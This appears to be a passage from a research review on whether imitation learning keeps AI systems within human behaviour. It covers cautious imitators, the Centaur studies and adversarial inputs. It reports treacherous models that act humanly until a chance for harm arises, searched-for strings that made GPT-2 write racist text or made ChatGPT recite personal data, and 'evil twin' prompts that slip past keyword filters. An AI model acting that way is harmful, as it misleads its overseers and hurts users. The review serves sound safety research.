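π_I(a|h) ≤ c · π_H(a|h),

where π_I is the imitator's policy. The probability of a sequence of T actions is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the world responds in the same way whoever acts. Any sequence is therefore at most c^T times as likely under the imitator as under the human. Adding up all the sequences in which an event occurs gives

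P_imitator(event) ≤ c^T · P_human(event).

Under this bound, the imitator would never cause an event that the human would never cause. But small excesses in probability compound over many actions. If c = 1.01, so that no action is more than 1% likelier from the imitator than from the human, the factor after 1,000 actions is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. An event that a person would cause once in a billion runs could then happen once in about 48,000 runs. To keep the factor below 2 over 1,000 actions, c would have to be below 1.0007.

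Ordinary training does not establish such a bound for any c. The bound has to hold after every history, including histories that don't appear in the training data. It also limits how far the imitator can overestimate an action's probability, while training mainly penalizes underestimates.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed in 2021 meets this condition by asking the demonstrator for help, with probability θ, when its plausible models disagree. Because it otherwise uses the lowest probability that any of those models gives an action, it chooses an action on its own no more often than the demonstrator would, as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among them. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses that action with the usual probability. Together these give

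π_I(a|h) ≤ (1 + θ) · π_H(a|h).

The factor c is thus 1 + θ, which approaches 1 as the imitator asks less often.

When the clerk gets her first invoice in dollars, one model that fits her log predicts that she will approve it, and another predicts that she will refuse. The lowest probability that either model gives each action is zero, so the imitator asks her. An ordinary imitator would average the two models and might approve. The clerk's answer becomes new data that helps to fill the gap in the training data.

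The imitator cannot use every conceivable model, because it would then never stop asking the demonstrator what to do. It ranks the models by weight, which is their probability given the demonstrator's past choices, and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

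Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, the sum of θ³ over the imitator's entire future is no more than

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. This allows the imitator to ask infinitely many questions, but they must become rarer. It also leads to a bound on KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), the direction that ordinary training leaves unchecked. The bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average divergence per step approaches zero.

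Their Theorem 5 limits the probability of any event that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. Let p be its probability over t steps if the demonstrator always acts, and q the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model remains on the list. The proof shows that

p ≥ q · exp[−(t²s/q)^(1/3)],

and the theorem rearranges this into an upper limit on q. As p approaches zero, so does the limit on q, though much more slowly.

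With two actions, α = 0.01 and w = 0.1, s is 504 million. Over ten steps, Theorem 5 then guarantees that q is below 1 only if p is less than about e^(−3,694), or 10^(−1,604). The simpler step-by-step bound does much better here. Since θ can never exceed 1, the probability can at most double at each step, so q is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times p. It takes about 1.5 billion steps before Theorem 5 gives useful limits for larger values of p than the step-by-step bound does.

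Both bounds also exclude cases where the true model drops off the list, which has a probability of up to 10% in this example. Reducing that to one in a million would require α = 10⁻⁷, but then s would be 10¹⁵ times as large. The theorem proves that such a guarantee is possible, but it does not provide a usable safety margin. Cohen and colleagues believe the bounds could be much tighter.

The argument depends on realisability, the assumption that the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator considers from the start. If none of its models takes account of currency, they may all agree that the clerk would approve a dollar invoice. The imitator would then approve it without asking, even if she would refuse. Agreement between the models is evidence of what she would do only if they include one that resembles her. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic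 in many settings, because no computer model will match a person exactly. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough, but do not prove it.

### How many questions would it need to ask?

Cohen presented the method in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. Christiano replied that the number of questions could be enormous. He imagined N models of a person, only one of them correct, and N decisions. For most decisions, a single bad model predicts a different action from all the others. For one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action, and only the correct model predicts something else.

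Each day, one model's prediction differs from the rest. The imitator cannot safely ignore that model, so it has to ask every time. If the models all start with the same weight w, the number of questions is N = 1/w. Christiano thought the true model of a person might start with a weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make the number of questions hopelessly large. Cohen accepted the conclusion for this example and said his own bound was even worse.

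But he thought the example was unrealistic, because most wrong models would fail early. If each answer eliminated half of them, a thousand answers would reduce the total by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The hardest to eliminate would be treacherous models, which predict people perfectly until a good opportunity for harm arises. The risk depends on how much weight these models have compared with the true one.

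Christiano and Cohen disagreed about this ratio. Christiano would not have been surprised if the intended model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, which would give the treacherous model 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. Cohen expected the treacherous model to take more bits, because it has to predict what the person would do and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler to describe than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

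In the same discussion, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that requires fewer questions when the demonstrator has two choices and always makes the same one in the same situation. Suppose the malign models have a combined weight of at most ε and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The imitator asks only when both choices still have some support and their total weights differ by no more than ε. Otherwise the malign models cannot have changed the result. The imitator then asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this is a little over 100, compared with 10,000 for 1/δ.

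Christiano agreed that this settled the problem for such demonstrators, but thought ε/δ could itself be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also doubted that efficient systems would keep many models running at once, since a trained neural network is more like a single best guess.

### "Wouldn't" and "mightn't"

The same cautious imitator can replace the base model in reinforcement learning. If the true model is on its list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so any agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of those people. KL divergence doesn't guarantee this in general, because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. An agent with a finite budget therefore cannot take an action that the trusted people would never take.

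An ordinary base model rules out only actions that it predicts, with confidence, people would never take, so an agent can exploit any action the model is uncertain about. Under Cohen and colleagues' slogan, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", an action is forbidden if there is a plausible chance that people would never take it. With the clerk's dollar invoice, an agent limited by the ordinary model is free to pursue approval if approval is rewarded, while an agent limited by the cautious model has to ask.

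Cohen and colleagues have not been able to test this proposal, because nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently. Training several networks and looking for where they disagree might be a start. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, since the networks might all fail to account for the same possibility.

The restriction would also block useful actions that people would not think of. One participant in the online discussion doubted that this makes imitation more limited than reinforcement learning, because where people can predict which results deserve a reward, they can probably also predict what normal behaviour looks like. Another replied that imitation is more limited, because people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept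 that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

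## What do experiments show about each kind of departure?

Participants in many psychology experiments can respond only by pressing one of a few keys, so an imitator can depart from them only by giving non-human responses. The experiments also provide a record of what thousands of people did, which most tests of language models lack.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each session as text. The text gives the instructions, then what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see how many points they win or lose. The researchers used these records to train Centaur, a language model meant to predict and simulate people in any experiment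 that can be described in words.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta. They left its parameters unchanged and trained new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They scored the model only on its predictions of what participants did, not on its predictions of the surrounding text, and never rewarded it for winning points. Centaur is therefore a pure imitator, and its mistakes cannot come from reinforcement learning.

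### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice, they took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the key the person pressed, and then averaged the results. Lower scores are better. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and then repeated the comparison on experiments missing from the training data:

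| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur's score of 0.44 is what a model would get if it gave every choice that people made a probability of 64%. The equivalent probability is 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

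The comparison is a little unfair to the older models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to one person and then predict that person's later choices, whereas here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to.

The new experiments were only moderately unfamiliar. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, and the training data already included slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, because Binz and colleagues had kept all such studies out of the training data. Centaur's advantage over Llama in these tests is evidence that imitation can carry over to new inputs. But these were all sensible experiments that somebody had run on people, so they provide little evidence about how Centaur handles inputs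 that make no sense or contradict themselves.

### Centaur without its instructions

In most of these experiments, Centaur predicts each choice after reading all the participant's earlier ones. Those alone can be very informative. If someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a model that knows only this habit scores

−(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.50,

compared with 0.69 for guessing between two keys. It would need to know nothing about slot machines or points.

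*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still beat the psychologists' models when the input contained no task. Once they removed the history of choices from other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and tried to mislead the model. They took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and altered the input in three ways. First, they deleted the instructions but kept the account of what each participant saw and did. Second, they deleted everything except the choices. Third, they kept the account but replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever came before or after.

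| Input | Tasks on which Centaur beat the psychologists' model |
|---|---|
| Instructions deleted | 4 of 4 |
| Instructions replaced by the order to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the choices left | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. A model that obeyed the instruction to press J would have given J nearly all the probability and scored very badly whenever a participant had pressed another key.

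Press coverage made the result sound stronger than it was. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* says that Centaur was told "Please choose option A" and continued to choose the correct answers. In the paper, the instruction was to answer J, and the researchers measured the probability Centaur gave to choices people had made under the original instructions, without letting it make its own choices. Its predictions also became significantly worse on every task under every alteration, so it must have been using some of what the researchers had changed.

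There is another reason to doubt that Centaur's predictions were non-human responses. The altered input contained an instruction to answer J, followed by the record of someone who often pressed another key. A sensible reader would soon conclude from the record that this person was ignoring the instruction.

Suppose 99% of people would obey the order, pressing a wrong key once in a thousand times, and the other 1% would ignore it and press J half the time. After someone presses another key once, the probability that they are ignoring the order rises from 1% to about 83%. After two such presses, it is 99.96%. From then on, an accurate imitator's predictions should hardly depend on the order. Only the first few predictions in each record can show whether Centaur would have predicted that a person would obey. A better test would give Centaur the order with no earlier choices, or with only Centaur's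 own earlier choices, and compare the result with what people do.

Later research has tried to separate the sources of information more carefully. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, for instance, a 2026 paper, writes the probability that a model like Centaur learns as

P(C_{t+1} | I, S_{1:t+1}, F_{1:t}, C_{1:t}),

where I is the instructions, S what the participant sees on each trial, F the feedback and C the choices. It distinguishes two shortcuts. A model might need only the past choices, or it might use the regular layout of the text to find them without using what any of the statements mean.

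Liu and Ding found that deleting everything but past choices from a model's input made it do worse on all four tasks. This suggests that the model uses more than past choices, but it may also have done worse because it had never been trained on such stripped-down input. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between removing information when testing a model and training a new model without that information. It also cites recent work by Oh and Gobet, who found that the information such models use varies from task to task.

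Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question what a good fit can show. They gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks without training them on human choices. Those models came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Systems that match people equally well on a familiar task can work differently inside, so their fit doesn't show how each would respond to something new.

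Live Science asked the researchers behind Centaur about Liu and Ding's findings but received no response before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the broader programme was "not refuted", since Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with its input intact. But he thought they had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

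### Centaur on its own choices

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than acting as the person would. A participant might choose one slot machine 55 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and choose the other for the remaining 45 trials. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it plays by itself, it never switches machines.

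An imitator in use can rely only on its own earlier choices, so this second kind of test is closer to the one that matters for safety. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way on three tasks and found largely humanlike behaviour. The horizon task measures how people balance trying uncertain options against choosing the one that looks best. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points on it, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In a second task, its simulated participants used the same mixture of strategies as real ones.

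The third task asked participants to predict the moves of another player in simple economic games. People find this easier when the other player is human than when it is an artificial agent with similar statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, correctly predicting 64% of human players' moves and 35% of artificial agents' moves. Predicting the artificial agents more accurately would have made it less like the human participants.

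Namazova and colleagues obtained worse results, partly on the same kinds of task. In one experiment, the first of two machines paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 trials. People usually change machines within several trials of such a swap. Across 32 simulated participants, Centaur shifted to the better machine only weakly and very unevenly. In some runs it stayed with the first machine throughout, and in others it moved between the two as if at random.

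A version of Llama that Meta had trained further to follow instructions predicted individual choices less accurately than Centaur did but switched between machines more convincingly. However, a standard learning formula, not people, made the choices that both models had to predict. The formula moves its estimate of a machine's value part of the way towards each new result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee sensible action, but weaker evidence of how far Centaur departs from people.

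Namazova and colleagues did have human data for the horizon task. People explore more when they know they have six free choices left than when they have one, and they move towards the better machine as the choices run out. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a psychologist's model, but its own choices showed neither pattern clearly. A model can explore at the wrong times and still get an average score close to people's, which may explain why Binz and colleagues found such similar totals. It does not explain why they also found a humanlike amount of exploration, so the two studies still partly conflict.

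Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or by shape, and adapt when it changes without warning. Centaur kept using an old rule more often than people did, and also abandoned a correct rule more often.

People make both of those mistakes, and a bored participant might well press the same key until the end of an experiment, so a single stuck run is within the human range. As with the clerk who approves one forged invoice, the evidence of a non-human response is how often it happens. With 32 runs, the study can show that Centaur's runs as a group differ from people's, but not that any particular run has a probability below one in a million.

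Centaur can still be useful as a stand-in for people despite these failures. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants in each of fifty experiments, developed theories from their choices, and checked the theories on ten experiments with people. It reports that theories built this way can generalise to humans. But the test looked at how often people chose each option from a pair, and an imitator can get these rates right while getting the order of the choices wrong.

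### A memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on abilities with well-known human limits. According to O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news story for Science, his team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people commonly manage about seven.

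Anyone can type 256 digits while reading them from a page, so this is a human output even though it looks non-human. It is implausible only from an ordinary participant in a memory test, who has seen the digits once and can no longer look at them. Centaur is never in that position, because the digits stay in its input. To avoid this answer, the model would have to learn from the description of the test that a person would have forgotten the digits.

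Bowers also reported that Centaur could be made to respond in "superhuman" times of one millisecond. Anyone can write "1 millisecond", but no person can see a signal and press a key that fast. If timing counts as part of the output, this is the only finding about Centaur that involves a non-human output. Otherwise, the output is just the written number, a human output given where no human would give it.

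*Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, led to "wildly implausible behaviour", which it attributes to the model's lack of basic human constraints. The criticism goes beyond the choice of training data, because a system can predict human records well without having the memory limits that shaped them. The difference appears when a new input would have strained a person's memory.

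### Ordinary text after meaningless input

Text models can receive almost any string of characters, including many that no person would write. Two findings from before 2025 showed that models can answer such strings with fluent, harmful text. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) describes work by Wallace and colleagues, who found seemingly nonsensical inputs that led several language models to write racist text. One of these models, GPT-2, was trained only to predict web text, so the result applies to pure imitators.

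In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that an odd input could make ChatGPT drop its usual conversational style and repeat passages from its training data word for word. Some of the passages contained real people's contact details. People had written these passages, so they were human outputs, but nobody would have answered the researchers' input with them.

ChatGPT had been trained further after learning to predict text, and that training did not encourage reciting web pages. The episode therefore looks more like a return to the underlying imitator's behavior than something the model learned from reinforcement learning. This makes it a warning about any safety measure that relies on later training to cover up behavior learned through imitation.

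People had to search for these inputs, and an ordinary user would be very unlikely to type one by accident. Companies have also had years to defend against the known examples. The findings show that inputs absent from every test can trigger harmful responses, but not how often a system would produce such responses in normal use.

### Prompts that only a machine would write

A computer can search for strings that have a chosen effect on a model. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found that many ordinary prompts have an "evil twin", a string that people cannot understand but that makes the model behave in a similar way. Many of these twins also worked on models other than the one used to find them, so they cannot be accidents of a single network.

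A person who received one of these strings would have no idea what the sender wanted. If the model competently answers the original question, it gives an output that a human could write but would not give in reply to that string. The answer need not be harmful, since an evil twin of a request for a cake recipe presumably produces a cake recipe. The danger is that a filter that looks for dangerous words in the request will find none.

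One possible explanation is that the strings only look meaningless, and the model responds to a few familiar words that a human reader overlooks. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found considerable support for this in *Evil twins are not that evil*, a study of six models. The last token of a machine-made prompt was often intelligible and strongly influenced the model's output. Human experts who examined the strings afterwards could also reliably identify the most influential tokens.

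This fits with how text models become fluent after unfamiliar input, since the words just before the answer strongly influence how it begins. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that some of their alterations affected machine-made prompts and natural language similarly. They suggest that machine-made prompts work because of how models process language in general.

*Unnatural language processing* had found larger differences in how the network processed machine-made and human prompts. The two kinds led to different activity at every level and activated different units. Both accounts may be partly right, because recognisable words can explain some of the effect even if the model handles the rest of the string in a way that has no counterpart in ordinary reading. To the extent that those words are responsible, the response is less alien than it first seems, since a person who noticed them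 might guess the same topic.

Some models in this line of research were trained to follow instructions as well as to predict text. This training could make a model more likely to treat meaningless input as a request and answer it. Results from those models are therefore weaker evidence about pure imitators than the results from GPT-2.

### Text that repeats itself

Evidence of non-human outputs is harder to find, and some of the usual examples do not quite fit the definition. The oldest example is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave GPT-2 ordinary openings and searched for the most likely continuation of each. The continuations they found often repeated the same phrase many times.

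Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase became more probable each time it appeared. If its probability reaches 90%, a program that always chooses the most likely continuation will repeat it forever, while one that samples from the same probabilities will leave the loop after about ten repetitions on average. They recommended sampling only from the most likely words, which avoids both the loop and the very improbable words that can derail ordinary sampling.

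Like the chess models that always played the most common move, GPT-2 was trained purely to imitate but did not choose its outputs by pure imitation. The same kind of setting made the chess models stronger but ruined GPT-2's prose.

Schoolchildren used to write one sentence a hundred times as a punishment, so a page of such repetition is a human output, even though it looks machine-made. By the definitions used here, moderate repetition is a non-human response when it follows the opening of a news story. It becomes a non-human output only when it is so long that no one would have the patience to write it or bother to paste it.

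### Reasoning that people cannot read

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a text predictor, mainly with rewards for correct answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek trained a successor, it added a reward for staying in one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

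Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models and found that most of them sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable answer. Claude models were the exception. The reasoning tended to become less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model continue from only the legible parts, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it reach the right answer. But when he sampled many responses to the same question, those with less legible reasoning were not more likely to be right.

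Anyone can type nonsense, people who speak two languages often mix them, and private notes can be unreadable to everyone except their author. But no person may be able to write pages of such text and reliably use it to reach correct answers. Whether this reasoning is a non-human output therefore depends on whether we consider only the characters or also their use in reaching those answers.

The questions were ordinary, so nobody had to search for a strange input. But the models were not pure imitators, because they were also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer and gave little or no reward for readable steps. Reinforcement learning similarly led the teacher agents in Cohen and colleagues' experiment to fall silent. These results are evidence about frontier models and give no reason to expect illegible reasoning from a system that only copies people.

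### Proofs that nobody had found

A new mathematical proof seems to be the best candidate for a useful non-human output. In an early case from January 2026, people used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to obtain a proof for problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about factorials. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

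Such a check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to determine by reading whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős had in mind and whether anyone had proved the same thing before.

Even a correct and original proof may be one that people could have found. If 50 mathematicians had seriously tried and failed, the rule of thumb for events that have never occurred would put the chance of success below about 6% per attempt. That limit is far above one in a million, and many open problems have had far fewer than 50 serious attempts.

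Chess gives clearer evidence, because the best players have tried for centuries to play as well as they can, and engines consistently beat them. In mathematics, a long series of proofs on problems many experts had attempted would be much more convincing than any single result. The systems involved had also been trained with reinforcement learning and often had tools for checking their work, so we can't tell from their successes what imitation alone could achieve.

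| Finding | Kind of departure | Pure imitator? | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur still predicts the original choices after an order to answer J | Unclear, since the record shows a person ignoring the order | Yes | Altered by researchers |
| Centaur keeps choosing a machine that has stopped paying | Non-human response, if it happens too often | Yes | Natural |
| Centaur recalls 256 digits | Non-human response for an ordinary participant | Yes | Designed to test a human limit |
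| GPT-2 writes racist text after a meaningless string | Non-human response | Yes | Searched for |
| ChatGPT recites its training text | Non-human response | No | Searched for |
| Models answer unintelligible "evil twins" of ordinary prompts | Non-human response, less clearly so where familiar words remain | Some | Searched for |
| GPT-2 repeats a phrase without end | Non-human response, or non-human output at extreme length | By training, but not in how it chose words | Natural |
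| Reasoning models write illegible text and answer correctly | Possibly a non-human output | No | Natural |
| AI systems prove a result that nobody had proved | Not shown to be a non-human output | No | Natural |

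## How can one tell what a human would do with the same input?

To call an imitator's response non-human, we need to know how people respond to the same input. Researchers testing Centaur had records of thousands of people doing the same experiments. There is usually no such record for a meaningless string of characters, because hardly anyone has ever received that string.

Suppose a system that imitates a clerk receives the message "zq ]] tulip 40 40 --" and approves a payment. To judge that approval, we could show the message to real clerks, work out what they would probably do, or decide that no human standard exists for such a message.

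Showing the message to clerks can refute the claim that an imitator is faithful, but it can rarely confirm the claim to the standard that safety requires. If two clerks out of 200 approve, approval is well within the human range. If none approves, the rule of thumb for events that have never occurred shows only that the probability of approval is below about 1.5%, a much weaker bound than one in a million, and an attacker could always type a different message. A sample this small can still reveal a large difference in frequency, such as an imitator that always approves when none of the 200 clerks does.

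The person must also have seen what the imitator has seen. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes that the imitator hand a decision to real people whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount from their answer, which would mostly happen in novel situations. One participant in the discussion objected that the imitator might run much faster than people, who could not see everything it had seen. The plan's proposer thought people could still do well after reviewing only the last 100 or so actions. But they would then be responding to only part of the imitator's input, and their answer might differ from that of someone who had seen all of it.

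It is easier to infer what a human would do than to test it. For example, most people who get a message that makes no sense ask what the sender meant or ignore it. This generalization covers every meaningless message, so it extends the safety argument to inputs that nobody has tested. The argument then depends on our being right about people and on the imitator having learned the same habit.

If we decide that no standard exists for what a human would do with the input, the approval no longer counts as a departure from human behaviour, but the money is still lost. The earlier bound on a dangerous event, P_imitator(E) ≤ P_human(E) + δ, gives no guarantee here because P_human(E) is undefined. A limit on outputs still applies, but it allows approvals. Developers would need a separate rule for these inputs, such as taking no action until a person has reviewed them.

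Vision researchers face the same difficulty. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that it is hard to say what the right label is for an image that does not show a real object. They made small changes to real photographs and kept each photograph's original label as the right answer. They also distinguish mistakes from disagreement with human judgement, because if the two were the same, no image could fool people.

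### Guessing what a computer will call a pattern

Standard image classifiers learn to copy the people who labelled their training pictures, without reinforcement learning. Researchers can search for patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a classifier confidently labels as a bagel or a robin. One group described such patterns as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which was an inference about what people would see.

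Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested that inference in eight experiments, most of them with 200 participants. In the first, people saw 48 patterns one at a time and chose between the label given by AlexNet, an image classifier, and a label taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels, and about 88% of them agreed with AlexNet more often than chance would predict. The result was similar when the researchers asked people what each picture was instead of asking them to "think like a machine".

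Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. The 88% figure is the share of people counted as agreeing with AlexNet, and a person could be counted by matching it on two of the 48 patterns. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded people would also appear to agree with it. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched AlexNet on half the patterns or more.

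Dujmović and colleagues then ran experiments of their own. In one, they took ten of the patterns and gave people four labels for each. For half of the 200 participants, the wrong labels were things that shared an obvious feature with the pattern. A glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano, came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. The other half got wrong labels chosen at random. This is how often people agreed with the network on average:

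| Choice offered | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one (Zhou and Firestone) | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice (Zhou and Firestone) | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer (Zhou and Firestone) | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" (Zhou and Firestone) | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Four labels, random alternatives (Dujmović and colleagues) | 49.8% | 25% |
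| Four labels, similar-looking alternatives (Dujmović and colleagues) | 28.5% | 25% |

People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, which helps much less when every label fits. The network chose from all 1,000 of its labels and was more than 99% confident in its answer.

Even so, one such answer from the network is not a non-human response by the definition used here, because a label that 10% or even 2% of people choose has a probability far above one in a million. The network departs from human behaviour by giving that answer every time. The experiments also forced people to choose a label. If they could have answered freely, many would probably have said "an orange squiggle", which was not an option. The network couldn't give that answer either, so the comparison is fair, but it shows little about what people would do if they were free to say that the question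 made no sense.

### The same picture, seen briefly or at leisure

Elsayed and colleagues altered ordinary photographs, rather than meaningless patterns, to fool ten networks. They then showed the photographs, for about 63 milliseconds each, to 38 people, who had to choose between two animals, such as a cat and a dog, or two vegetables.

Any added noise might make a photograph harder to recognise. The researchers therefore also tested photographs with the same changes added upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the altered photographs than on the originals, and 22 did worse on them than on the photographs with upside-down changes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog when the photograph had been altered to make the networks classify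 it as a dog. They chose the networks' answer more often than chance would predict.

With unlimited time, people generally recognised the altered photographs correctly. How people label a picture depends on how long they look at it, so viewing time is part of the input. An imitator that calls a spider a snake might match the answer of someone who glimpsed the picture but not of someone who studied it. Developers who collect human answers have to decide which of these people they want to copy.

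Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). People saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. No pixel changed by more than a set limit, which ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. In three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 participants, the changes shifted people's choices in the direction the networks predicted, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the others.

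These results weaken the assumption that such changes don't affect people, which we might have kept without the experiments. But they don't show that people respond as the networks do. A small preference between two pictures of an elephant is very different from confidently calling one of them a clock.

### Inputs that only the network recognises

Researchers can also search directly for inputs that a network treats as ordinary and people do not. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activity that a natural image caused at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it caused nearly the same activity there. The network gives the resulting image, called a model metamer, the same label as the original, however different the two look to a person.

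The researchers asked people to sort these images into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of a network were usually recognisable, but for those from the last stages people did little better than chance (about 6%). This happened with all ten standard networks, which they tested in two groups with 22 and 21 participants. The same happened with sound, when 20 people tried to identify a spoken word from 793 possibilities. Changes to a network's design or training made its metamers easier to recognise but did not close the gap.

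If a second network could not recognise a metamer, people usually could not either. This suggests an easy way to decide which human answers to collect. Developers could first show people the inputs that their own imitator handles confidently and other models do not. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses people's judgements during the search for metamers.

Most of the networks in these studies date from between 2012 and the early 2020s, so the failures described are those of older networks. Veerabadran and colleagues wrote in 2023 that as networks grew larger and had more training data, they were catching up with people on distorted images and had overtaken them on some kinds of noise, but that networks and people still made systematically different errors.

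### Equally accurate, but wrong about different things

Overall accuracy cannot reveal that kind of difference. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which compares two observers item by item. It counts how often both are right or both are wrong, then subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

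c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement. A κ of 1 means that the observers get exactly the same items wrong. A κ of 0 means that their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of a set of pictures right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8² = 64% of the pictures and both are wrong on 0.2² = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 70%, then κ = 0.02/0.32 ≈ 0.06. In a test with 160 pictures, that is only about three more matches than chance predicts, though 70% sounds like substantial agreement. At the same accuracy, agreement could range from 60%, if they never got the same picture wrong, to 100%, if they got exactly the same pictures wrong.

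Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people had classified each image after seeing it for a fifth of a second. The average κ between pairs of people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.066 between people and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The κ between the two networks was 0.711.

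People disagree about which pictures are hard, so even a perfect imitator of one person would not reach a κ of 1 with everyone else. A fair target is therefore the consistency between people.

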